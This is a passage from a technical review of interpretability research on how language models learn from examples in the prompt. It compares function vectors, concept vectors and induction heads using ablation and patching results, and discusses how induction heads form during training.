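| English word pairs | French word pairs | 0.22 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | French word pairs | 0.12 | 4 |
| English word pairs | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 |
| French word pairs | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 |

Outputs from multiple-choice prompts clearly help with word pairs, so they contain information about the concept that works outside their own format. Outputs from word-pair prompts give almost no help with multiple choice, which also requires the model to compare options and name a letter, steps that word pairs don't involve.

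### Concept vectors

The patching method finds heads that change the answer, but these may not be the heads that represent the concept most abstractly. To look for those, Opiełka and colleagues compared each head's outputs on every pair of prompts. A head scored highly if its outputs were more alike for prompts that shared a concept than for prompts that didn't, regardless of format. They then added the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to get a concept vector.

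Concept vectors grouped mainly by concept, though some trace of the format remained. In each of the four models, the top five concept heads and the top five function-vector heads did not overlap. There was some overlap further down the rankings. In Llama 3.1 8B, 28 heads were in the top 100 on both measures, compared with about 10 expected by chance.

The next test used prompts with conflicting examples, three pairs of English antonyms followed by two English-to-French translations. Given the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B favours the start of the French "salé" and gives "sweet" a probability of 2 per cent. The researchers added antonym vectors from each format and recorded which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points:

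| Vector comes from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
| French word pairs | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

The French function vector produces what are presumably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". The multiple-choice vector produces the bracket that comes before an option's letter. The concept vector gives the English antonym each time. Concept vectors extracted from English prompts promoted the Spanish antonym when the conflicting examples were in Spanish, so they don't simply favour English words.

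In the two large models, function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed answers towards French almost as strongly as vectors from French prompts did. The vectors seem to encode something like "use the foreign language", with the rest of the prompt determining which language that is.

Across all seven concepts, concept vectors usually had smaller effects than function vectors whose format matched the prompt. They had almost no effect on prompts without examples. They can strengthen a task that the prompt already suggests, but they can't start one. (In these tests the researchers multiplied both kinds of vector by 10 or 15, so the effects show what the vectors encode better than how strongly they act in an ordinary run.)

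The paper proposes two explanations for why a model would have both concept heads and function-vector heads. Concept heads may detect the relation, and function-vector heads may then carry it out. Alternatively, the concept heads may be a parallel backup circuit that isn't normally needed. The second explanation is consistent with patching never having picked out the concept heads. It also fits the similar depths of the two groups, which leave little room for one to feed the other. Ablation could help decide between the explanations, because removing the concept heads should harm performance by itself if they detect the relation, but only once the function-vector heads are gone if they are a backup.

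### Output templates, images and instructions

A much smaller study found an even stricter dependence on format. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, ran Llama-3.2-3B on examples of one task and replaced the hidden states at all the example answers with states from another task. When both tasks had similar outputs, such as writing a word in capitals and repeating it, the model switched to the new task up to 96 per cent of the time, but the average over 56 pairs of tasks was only 16.7 per cent. There was no transfer between capitalising a word and capitalising it with a full stop, or between giving a word's length as "5" and as "five". Changing sentiment labels from "positive" and "negative" to "good" and "bad" made almost no difference, so the transfer does not depend on particular words.

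Cheng and Zhang also found that replacing the state at one position never transferred a task, the result their title refers to. They replaced it at the end of the last example and at the start of the query. Hendel and colleagues replaced it at the last position before the answer, so the two results don't contradict each other.

Models that also process images provide evidence for a more general representation. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) took task vectors from text examples, such as "Persimmon: orange" for the colour of a food, and inserted them while the model processed a picture. Across six tasks, the model Idefics2 reached 51 per cent accuracy with this method, compared with 18 per cent with the same text examples in the prompt and 43 per cent with image examples. Vectors from the language model that Idefics2 was built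 on worked about as well, at 52 per cent, although that model had never processed an image.

So a task vector can still work after a change from text to pictures. However, the answer in these tasks is always a short piece of text, even when the query is a picture. The results are compatible with those of Cheng and Zhang if the vectors depend much more on the form of the output than on that of the input. This would not explain why Opiełka and colleagues found a split between formats even when both required a word.

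Luo and colleagues also derived working vectors from written instructions, and these complemented the ones from examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues investigated whether instructions and examples involve the same heads in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025). They replaced the examples with short instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city", and the shuffled examples with text that gives no information about the task. Across about 50 tasks, the resulting vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent in the best models.

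The top attention heads for instructions and for examples were mostly different. Of the top 20 for each, seven were shared in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. Four is still about ten times the overlap expected by chance in the larger model, so the two mechanisms are related. In the shared heads, the outputs for instructions and examples become more alike in later layers.

The overlap is also lopsided. Davidson and colleagues built mixed vectors, using either instructions or examples to choose the heads and the other to compute those heads' average outputs. Heads found with instructions worked fairly well with outputs from examples, and the reverse combination was mostly worse. Instruction vectors improved mainly during the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, whereas example vectors already worked well before it.

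Adding both vectors usually helped more than adding either alone, perhaps because they contain different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice helped about as much, so part of the benefit comes from a stronger intervention. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a common representation may exist that their method didn't find.

### Why one vector cannot swap two items

Some failures have more to do with compressing a task into one vector than with format. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* proposes that an injected task vector acts like a single worked example, made by blending the real ones. Wang and colleagues found that function vectors are close to weighted sums, which supports the idea of blending but not the claim that the blend works like an example.

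The argument starts from a simplified transformer without the softmax, trained on linear regression problems. Given examples with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_i$, one layer of such a model can predict the answer to a query $x$ as

$$\hat y = Wx,\qquad W=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i^\top$$

Each example adds one term to the matrix $W$. Several examples can give $W$ a high rank, meaning that its outputs can vary in many independent directions. If a single blended example with input $\bar x$ and output $\bar y$ replaces them all, then $W=\bar y\,\bar x^\top$, which has rank one, so the output is a multiple of $\bar y$ for every query.

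Consider a task that changes the case of a letter, so that "a" becomes "A" and "A" becomes "a". Let the code for "a" be $(1,0)$ and the code for "A" be $(0,1)$. With both examples available, and leaving out the factor $1/n$,

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix swaps the two codes, as it should. Blending the examples equally gives the input $(1,1)$ and the output $(1,1)$, so

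$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both "a" and "A" now produce $(1,1)$, a tie between the two letters. Unequal weights would break the tie, but the same letter would score higher for both queries, so one answer would always be wrong.

No other rank-one matrix can do better. Every output of a rank-one matrix $W$ is a multiple of one direction, so if $W$ sends $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $x$, then $x=cy$ for some number $c$. Applying $W$ to both sides gives $y=cx=c^2y$, so $c$ is 1 or −1. $W$ can therefore swap two codes only if they are identical or exact opposites.

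LLaMA-7B behaves much as this predicts. The table gives accuracy in per cent for each direction separately and for prompts that mix the two.

| Task | Vector, one way | Vector, other way | Ten examples, mixed | Vector, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 91 | 99 | 100 | 55 |
| Singular and plural | 78 | 89 | 76 | 51 |
| Present tense and "-ing" form | 95 | 97 | 80 | 41 |
| English and Italian | 78 | 74 | 70 | 47 |

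In the mixed letter task, the vector usually produces the right letter but in a more or less random case. Antonyms are an exception, where the vector scores 73 per cent against 83 for examples. The paper treats them as the case where the two codes are opposites. A simpler explanation is that finding an opposite is the same task in both directions, so the model does not need to infer the direction.

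The linear argument is too strong if applied literally to a real model. A rank-one matrix can't do even the one-way task of capitalising letters, because it would map "a" and "b" to multiples of the same vector, yet LLaMA-7B does this task with 91 per cent accuracy. Since later layers supply the separate answers, the result is more convincing as an account of how a vector selects an operation. One vector can select one stored operation, but the mixed task requires choosing between two operations depending on the query.

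If a single vector is not enough to represent a task, several might work better. In the paper's test of this idea on LLaMA-13B, injecting a different task vector at the arrow in every example, as well as after the query, raised accuracy on mixed tasks with four examples from 70.4 to 72.5 per cent. The gain was in the predicted direction but small.

### Rules spread over several examples

One example can identify the task of naming a capital, because the model already has the association. Other rules only become clear from several examples together. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, gave LLaMA-7B strings of random letters labelled 1 if they had more than five characters and 0 otherwise. The model reached 70 per cent accuracy on capitals with a single example, but needed more than seven examples to pass 80 per cent on the string task.

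They tried two kinds of patch on each task, where chance accuracy is 50 per cent. In the first, they inserted a task vector at the last position, as Hendel and colleagues had done. In the second, they gave the model examples with random labels and replaced the hidden states at all the answers with those from a run with correct labels.

| Rule | Correct examples | Averaged task vector | All answer positions |
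|---|---|---|---|
| String length, two letters used | 78 | 61 | 66 |
| String length, all letters used | 72 | 56 | 63 |
| Digit is 5 or more | 64 | 62 | 60 |
| Second number at least the first, 8 examples | 57 | 51 | 53 |
| Second number at least the first, 16 examples | 71 | 56 | 61 |

Patching the answer positions recovers more performance than the task vector does on every rule except the digit rule. The differences are modest and the model is weak at most of these tasks, so the table is only moderate evidence. In a separate test with eight examples of the string task, patching the answer positions in the middle layers restored roughly normal performance, while a single task vector left performance near chance.

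The answer positions seem to hold more than a record of each example. Zheng and colleagues erased string-length information from these positions and found that accuracy barely fell in the middle layers, where patching works best. By that point the model may have converted "four letters, labelled 0" into something closer to the rule. On capitals, patching the answers also worked, but at earlier layers than patching the task vector did. This suggests the model first stores information at each example and then gathers it at the last position. For the string task, the gathering step seems to be missing or incomplete.

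Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, measured how many dimensions task information occupies in Llama-3-8B's 4,096-dimensional residual stream. They corrupted prompts about factual relations, then restored only a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions. This recovered 78.8 per cent of the lost accuracy, while restoring all the other dimensions recovered none. Task information is therefore compact, but it doesn't lie along a single direction. Each relation may still need only one vector, because the subspace has to cover a whole family of relations.

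### The negation test

*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* found that, on ordinary sentences in GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, function and task vectors worked better for finding a negating word than for finding its scope, which is the part of the sentence it negates. For finding the negating word, such as "not" in "I do not call customer service often", accuracy reached about 90 per cent in GPT-J and 80 per cent in Qwen. For scope, accuracy was between zero and 50 per cent, depending on the model and the required answer format.

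The study counted only sentences that the models handled correctly with ten examples, so the vectors failed to reproduce an ability that the models showed with a full prompt. The study suggests that the answer may be hard for one vector to control because it usually has several tokens, or that the models may not really grasp scope from examples. Answer length can't be the whole explanation, because the vectors also did badly in GPT-J when the answer was just the last word of the scope.

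Some evidence supports the second reason. With ten examples, GPT-J copied out the scope correctly 57 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for a simple baseline. On the last-word version, both models scored well below the baseline. Some of their correct answers may have come from shortcuts, in which case there may have been no general task representation for the vector to capture. Their scores on finding the negating word are not much better evidence of understanding, because the baseline matched both models.

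### Limits of the vector and limits of the mechanism

The swap and string-length results count only against the idea that one vector can hold any task. In both cases the model does much better with real examples in the prompt, so it has some way of using them that a single vector does not capture. This would be evidence of narrow rules if the missing part were special components for swapping case or counting letters, but the experiments do not suggest that. Patching the answer positions works for capitals as well as for string length. Negation scope is probably another such case, although the models perform too poorly on it to be sure.

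Format dependence is a more serious limit on generality because it affects whether the vector works in new contexts. An antonym vector that makes the model open a bracket has failed to transfer, even though another antonym vector works in ordinary prose. The separate heads for instructions are also evidence of limited generality, since they rule out a single channel that every task description must pass through.

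These limits apply more to what the heads write than to the heads themselves. In Llama 3.1 70B, some of the same heads affect the answer in all three formats and across seven concepts, although their outputs change with the format. A head that writes "antonym, as a word pair" on one prompt and "plural, as multiple choice" on another is too general to be one of the narrow rules that the strong heuristic-bundle account requires. But a model could need a separate entry for each combination of task and format, and each entry could trigger narrow associations in later layers. The arithmetic with list tasks is the best evidence against separate entries, but it works for only some of those tasks.

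## Which mechanism carries learning from examples

Adding a function vector to a model's activations can make it perform a task, but a model given real examples in its prompt may learn from them through heads other than those that produce function vectors. Induction heads are the older candidate. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, based on ablations in small models and correlations in large ones. Researchers can use few-shot prompts to test whether large models depend on these heads.

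### The evidence for induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested the hypothesis directly by measuring few-shot accuracy in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked heads by prefix matching on random tokens, replaced the outputs of the top 1 or 3 per cent with averages, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from doing the same to random heads in the same layers.

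In one task, each example is a string of four letters, labelled "Foo" if it repeats a pair (H X H X) and "Bar" if it is random. In another, each label stands for a pair of word categories, such as a fruit followed by an animal. The table gives percentage accuracy with ten examples for the letter task and twenty for a four-label version of the word task.

| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Top 3%, pattern blocked | Random 3% removed |
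|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, words | 78.3 | 55.2 | 40.8 | 45.2 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 61.2 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, words | 77.3 | 67.9 | 41.3 | 37.4 | 73.1 |

Removing about ten of Llama's 1,024 heads lowered its score on the letter task by 32 percentage points, while removing as many random heads lowered it by 5. The effect extends to ordinary language. When Llama had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, removing the top 1 per cent of heads eliminated 64 per cent of the improvement it got from ten examples, compared with 12 per cent for random heads.

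In the "pattern blocked" column, the heads stay in place but can't attend to whatever followed earlier tokens of the same kind as the current one. In Llama, this did somewhat less damage than removing the heads, and in InternLM2 it did more. Crosbie and Shutova conclude that the heads matter because of the induction pattern.

I don't think the blocking test can separate induction heads from function-vector heads. At the final colon of a prompt, induction heads attend to the tokens that followed earlier colons. These tokens are the answers in the examples, which function-vector heads also mostly attend to, so blocking attention to them would remove the information both kinds of head use. The prefix-matching score has the same weakness because it measures only attention.

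### Removing one kind of head and sparing the other

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They gave every head an induction score, based on its attention on repeated random tokens, and a function-vector score, based on Todd and colleagues' patching test on 26 tasks. Then they removed between 1 and 20 per cent of the heads and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 other tasks.

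The top 2 per cent of heads by induction score and the top 2 per cent by function-vector score were mostly different heads. Seven of the twelve models had no overlap, and the other five had 5 to 15 per cent. But the two scores were correlated, and in most models the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, while the top induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

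This correlation can distort an ablation even when the top sets don't overlap. In Pythia 6.9B, the top 2 per cent is about 20 heads. If the 20 function-vector heads are around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, then removing the top 10 per cent of induction heads will also remove many of them. An experimenter would then attribute the whole drop in accuracy to induction.

In a first round of ablations without any control for this, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing function-vector heads did the most damage, but that removing induction heads also did more than removing random ones. In the second round, they spared the top heads of the other kind. To remove $n$ induction heads, they took

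$$\text{the top } n \text{ by induction score from } \mathcal H\setminus \mathcal F_{2\%}$$

where $\mathcal H$ is the set of all heads and $\mathcal F_{2\%}$ the top 2 per cent for function vectors. They did the reverse for function-vector heads.

In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads did about as much damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy severely, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. Most of the few-shot damage in the first round therefore seems to have come from heads that scored well on both tests.

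The comparison slightly favors function-vector heads. They are identified by how much they raise the probability of right answers in few-shot prompts, so we would expect removing them to affect few-shot accuracy. Induction heads are identified by their attention on random tokens, which has no such built-in connection to few-shot accuracy. Using separate tasks for scoring and testing only partly corrects for this. The more informative result is that a large model can lose many of its strongest induction heads and do no worse than if it had lost random heads.

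Even the negative result concerns only the net effect of removing the heads. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* found that some function-vector heads in three Pythia models suppress the right answer. Some prefix-matching heads also suppress the token they attend to, including two of the top ten in an ordinary one-billion-parameter model that Şahin and colleagues trained. If an ablation removes helpful and harmful heads together, accuracy may hardly change even though both kinds were affecting the output.

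Heads also depend on one another. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "context matching heads", from which a researcher can tell which of several hidden patterns the text is following. Setting these heads' outputs to zero lowered the model's accuracy and made its induction heads attend less accurately. The harm from removing one group of heads can therefore come partly from disrupting another group.

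It's less clear that the overlap explains the 2024 results. Crosbie and Shutova removed only 1 or 3 per cent of heads, and at that level Yin and Steinhardt found little overlap in their own models. Those did not include the two models Crosbie and Shutova used, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Either these two have more overlap, or a few shared heads matter a great deal, or something about the tasks makes induction more useful.

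### Newer and larger models

The closest thing to a replication is *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* by Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026). They trained three models in the 3-billion-parameter class on the same 100 billion tokens. The first was a standard transformer. The second started with four layers and grew to 36 by repeatedly duplicating some of them. The third ran one block of layers twice in every pass. They then used the same control for overlap on 19 few-shot tasks.

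In all three models, removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did. But when Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of the heads, losing induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the standard one. The relative importance of the two mechanisms therefore depends partly on how the model is built, not only on its size.

No one appears to have published a run of the overlap control in a model above 7 billion parameters. This gap is serious because the claim is partly about what happens as models get larger. The trend also relies heavily on results from the Pythia family, and it doesn't appear in the scores themselves, as Yin and Steinhardt found no clear relation between model size and the strength of function-vector heads. Llama 2 had unusually low scores. Adding function vectors to Pythia 2.8B failed to restore most of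 its accuracy on prompts with shuffled labels.

### What the token-loss difference leaves out

The 2022 hypothesis was about the token-loss difference, and it is better supported on that measure. Yin and Steinhardt found that in models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although this gap shrank as models got larger. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, removing either kind had little more effect than removing random heads.

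Kapl and colleagues also measured the damage at every position in the text, which helps to explain why the two measures disagree. Let $\delta_{50}$ and $\delta_{500}$ be the amounts by which an ablation raises the loss at positions 50 and 500. The token-loss difference then changes by

$$\Delta(L_{50}-L_{500})=\delta_{50}-\delta_{500}$$

Suppose that removing one set of heads raises the loss by 0.30 at both position 50 and position 500. Prediction gets much worse, but the token-loss difference stays the same. If removing another set raises the loss by only 0.05 at position 50 and 0.20 at position 500, the difference falls by 0.15, even though removing these heads does less harm at both positions.

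The standard 3-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern. The damage from removing function-vector heads rose early in the text and then largely levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing with position. When Kapl and colleagues removed 9 per cent of the heads, removing function-vector heads still harmed late tokens more, but removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more. Induction heads affect this measure more because their contribution grows with the length of the text, which does not mean they are more important.

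Part of that growth comes from repetition, since a longer text has more earlier material to copy. The revised version of *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary model with the one trained with little pressure to copy. The ordinary model had a much better token-loss difference on normal text, but its advantage disappeared at positions where copying could not supply the right token.

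### When the answer is a label in the prompt

Crosbie and Shutova measured few-shot accuracy, so the choice of measure can't explain the disagreement with them. But their tasks differ from those of Yin and Steinhardt. In a task with the labels "Foo" and "Bar", the right answer is normally in the prompt, so a model can copy it. Yin and Steinhardt used queries whose answers don't appear among the examples.

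Şahin and colleagues provide a good measure of how much this matters. They tested both of their models with five examples per prompt, then again after excluding any example with the same answer as the query. Average accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Tasks | Ordinary model | Ordinary, answer excluded | Little copying | Little copying, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | 20.6 | 15.1 | 19.5 | 22.1 |
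| Three tasks on whole passages | 39.2 | 4.7 | 9.4 | 18.1 |

The passage tasks are news topics, sentiment and common-sense questions, which have few possible answers. On sentiment, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 64.6 to 2.7 per cent when the examples excluded the right label. Sentiment has only two labels, so all five examples then had the wrong one, and the model presumably repeated it. Much of the model's apparent skill at classification depends on copying a label from the prompt.

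The test with excluded answers probably overstates the other model's ability, since that model tends to avoid words it has already seen. It still shows that few-shot ability doesn't require strong copying when the answer has to come from somewhere else. Şahin and colleagues report that function-vector heads also developed in this model and remained important for such tasks.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, give a more specific account of what induction heads contribute to classification. They distinguish recognising which labels are possible from learning which label fits which input. A task-recognition head's output lies largely in the directions of the label words, so it makes all the labels more likely. A task-learning head raises the probability of the right label relative to the wrong ones.

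One study removed the top 3 per cent of either task-recognition heads or task-learning heads from Llama3-8B, then tested the model on seven classification datasets with eight examples per prompt. Without the task-recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels for the task, whether right or wrong, fell from nearly 100 to about 20 per cent. Removing the task-learning heads reduced that share by only about 10 per cent but lowered accuracy by about 30 per cent, so the model still usually gave a valid label but more often the wrong one.

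Removing induction heads had nearly the same effect as removing task-recognition heads, and the two groups overlapped far more than they would by chance. This fits Crosbie and Shutova's results well. A model that no longer limits its answers to "Foo" and "Bar" will fail at the letter task even if it can still detect the pattern.

However, the main experiments did not exclude function-vector heads from ablation, so losing those heads may have caused some of the damage. Yang, Cho and Inoue cite Yin and Steinhardt for a strong overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads, but that 2025 study found very little overlap between the top heads of each kind. The most direct test of whether function-vector heads contributed would be to run the overlap control on tasks with a fixed set of labels, in the models that Crosbie and Shutova used.

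The evidence for function-vector heads may also depend on the kind of task. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) looked for them in state-space models, which use a running memory instead of attention, and in hybrids that combine the two. The same few heads stood out consistently on tasks that require recalling knowledge, such as naming a capital, but the pattern was more diffuse on tasks that require understanding the context.

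### Symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads

The contrast between induction and function vectors is clearest if induction means copying tokens. Yang and colleagues describe symbolic induction heads, which predict the next role in a pattern such as A-B-A. These are harder to classify because, like function-vector heads, they are in the middle layers and attend mostly to the last item of each example.

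In Llama-3-70B, symbolic induction scores were almost unrelated to prefix matching but had a correlation of 0.82 with function-vector scores. Symbolic induction and function-vector scores therefore share about 67 per cent of their variation (0.82 squared). Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same.

The correlation of 0.82 between function-vector scores and symbolic induction scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because the function-vector scores come only from A-B-A and A-B-B prompts. Both scores measure how a head's output at the end of the prompt changes the answer to the same kind of problem, so a head that carries the rule should score high on both almost by definition. The correlation doesn't show that the same heads carry "antonym" or "capital of". Scoring each head on those tasks and comparing the result with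 its symbolic induction score would be a better test.

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, tested the connection causally in Gemma 2-2B. She summed the average outputs of 29 heads on prompts with ten examples to get a function vector for each rule, then added it to prompts with no examples. Finally, she disabled either the symbolic induction heads or the retrieval heads, which turn the predicted role back into a token. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

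| Rule | No vector | Vector | Vector, no symbolic induction heads | Vector, no retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-A | 1 | 86 | 65 | 13 |
| A-B-B | 11 | 89 | 89 | 29 |

Adding the vector completely replaces the symbolic induction heads on one rule and partly replaces them on the other. It can't replace the retrieval heads, which have to use the information the vector supplies. The vector therefore does much the same job as the symbolic induction heads' output. But Wessel built it from heads she had selected by analyzing the same circuit, and multiplied it by 25 before adding it. The experiment is good evidence about what the vector does, but it provides little evidence about whether an independent search for function-vector heads would find the same ones.

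*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes another intermediate case, using sums whose answers are all one too high, such as 2 + 2 = 5. It traced the model's ability to continue this pattern to a circuit structured like an induction circuit. The heads in this circuit write "+1" into the residual stream at the equals sign instead of copying a token, and each head supplies a different part of the function. The study found similar circuits in Llama and Mistral models.

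I think "induction" describes how a head finds its information, by attending to what came after an earlier position like the current one, while "function vector" describes what the head's output does to the rest of the model. One head can satisfy both descriptions if it attends to the answers in earlier examples and copies a role or a relation. This would help explain why function-vector heads get fairly high prefix-matching scores. If heads do work this way, the ablations by Yin and Steinhardt are evidence against token copying as the main driver of few-shot learning, but not against the broader idea of matching and copying.

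### Two circuits in a small transformer

In a real language model, it's hard to know whether the model learns something new from a prompt or only uses it to identify a task it already knows. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, used a setting where the two can be distinguished exactly. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of $K$ Markov chains. A Markov chain moves between states at random, and the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Here, each chain has ten states and its own table of these probabilities.

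One way to predict the next state is to count. If state 3 has occurred eight times so far and state 7 came next on six of those occasions, the estimate is 6/8, or 0.75. In general,

$$\hat P(\tau\mid\mu)=\frac{N(\mu\to\tau)}{N(\mu)}$$

where $N(\mu)$ is the number of times that state $\mu$ has occurred with a successor and $N(\mu\to\tau)$ the number of times that $\tau$ came next. This works for any chain, including ones the model never met in training, but it has nothing to offer for a state that has not occurred yet.

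Another way is to work out which of the $K$ chains produced the sequence and look up the answer in a stored table:

$$\hat P(\tau\mid\mu)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}P(k\mid\text{sequence})\,T_k(\mu,\tau)$$

Here $T_k$ is the table for chain $k$. This method predicts well from a shorter sequence and can handle states that have not yet occurred, but the model has to store all $K$ tables in its weights.

The transformers learned both methods, using a different circuit for each. Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits by replacing the information on one connection at a time with its average and checking how much the predictions changed. In both circuits, the first attention layer attends to the previous state. The counting circuit then uses an induction head, which finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages over what followed them. In the recognition circuit, the second attention layer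 gathers information from across the whole sequence into a representation of the chain, which works roughly like a task vector. Later parts of the network combine this representation with the current state to produce the stored probabilities.

The circuit a model learns depends on how many chains it was trained on. With few chains, it recognises them and fails on new ones. With many, it counts, probably because it can no longer reliably store and retrieve all the tables. With an intermediate number, it learns to count first and later switches to recognition.

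The parallel with language models is suggestive but loose, since an antonym task has no table of ten states and a language model has seen far more than $K$ tasks. If large models perform few-shot tasks mainly by recognition, their performance is weaker evidence against narrow rules than it would be if they used induction, because induction works by counting and can handle sequences for which the model has no stored rule. But recognition isn't necessarily limited to known tasks. Gibson and colleagues found that some designs of a simplified model of the recognition circuit could also predict chains that were not in the training set.

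## How these mechanisms form during training

Language models acquire their mechanisms in a particular order, as did some of the small transformers that Gibson and colleagues trained. Induction heads appear early and quite suddenly, while function-vector heads appear much later and strengthen gradually. Some function-vector heads start out copying tokens.

### The 2022 phase change

Olsson and colleagues saved copies of their models throughout training and measured each copy in the same way. In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference stayed below 0.15 nats for roughly the first 2.5 billion tokens, rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion, and then hardly changed. At 0.4 nats, a model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads appeared during the same period, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens,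 which was only 1 or 2 per cent of the way through training for the large models.

The training loss has a bump at the same point. Because the loss averages over a huge number of tokens, many abilities that interest researchers, such as arithmetic, would have too small an effect on it to see. Before the bump, models gain little from context beyond about 50 tokens, but after the bump, longer context keeps helping. One-layer models show no bump, form no induction heads and never get much better at using context. Olsson and colleagues call the whole event a phase change, by analogy with melting ice.

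The shared timing leaves other explanations open. Models that shared a dataset saw the same text in the same order, although a second set of small models, which saw only books, went through the same change. No scheduled change in the training settings seems to cause it. Each large model has only about 15 saved copies, mostly made each time the number of training steps doubled, so it is hard to judge how abruptly the large models changed. The most serious alternative is that other combinations of heads in different layers form during the same window. Large models have more heads available for such combinations, which might account for more of the improvement than induction heads do.

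The token-loss difference settles at about 0.4 in every model, from those with two layers to those with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text. A model can therefore change a great deal after the phase change without affecting this difference. Olsson and colleagues accept that their case for induction heads is stronger at the phase change than at the end of training.

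### Moving the phase change with smeared keys

If induction heads cause the improvement, then making them easier to form should bring it forward. Olsson and colleagues removed the need for a previous-token head in an earlier layer by blending, or "smearing", each key with the one before it:

$$k'_j=\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+\big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own number $\alpha$, which $\sigma$ converts to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose $\sigma(\alpha)=0.1$ for one head, and the query from token A scores 12 against A's key and zero against any other. In the text A B C A, the position of B scores $0.9\times 12=10.8$, while the position of the first A scores 1.2. The head therefore attends to B and copies it, without relying on an earlier layer.

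If induction is the main cause, one-layer models should now improve at using context, and two-layer models should improve sooner than before. If it is only one of several major causes, the timing should change for part of the improvement and stay the same for the rest. In the experiment, one-layer models did acquire the ability and two-layer models acquired it earlier, which is consistent with induction being the main cause.

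This is stronger evidence than timing alone, because many things change together during the phase change, and the timing fits any mechanism that forms then. The researchers changed one feature of the architecture, chosen because of what induction requires, and the improvement shifted with it. But the change also makes some other patterns easier to learn, because a smeared key gives a head information about the previous token for any purpose. The models trained with smeared keys had only one or two layers. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction is the minimal mechanism for a large improvement in these models, but not that it remains the whole explanation in larger ones.

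### Predicting when induction heads appear

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for a formula that gives the moment in advance. They trained models of 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text, with different batch sizes (the number of texts per update of the weights) and context sizes (the number of tokens per text). To locate the start of the jump, they fitted three straight segments to the score of each model's best induction head and took the first bend. With six Pythia models added, they had 35 data points, and these gave

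$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

where $U$ is the number of updates before induction heads start to form, $B$ the batch size and $C$ the context size. For batches of 16 texts with 1,024 tokens each,

$$U\approx\frac{574{,}000}{2.79\times 73.5}\approx 2{,}800$$

Each update covers 16,384 tokens, so this is about 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size would cut the number of updates by 23 per cent but raise the number of tokens needed by 55 per cent, because each update would use twice as much text.

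Model size made no measurable difference, even though the largest Pythia model had over 100 times as many parameters as the smallest model in the study. The formula also predicted the start of the jump well for models left out when fitting it. For the Pythia models, which were trained with batches of 1,024 sequences and contexts of 2,048 tokens, it puts the start of the jump at about 390 updates, or 820 million tokens.

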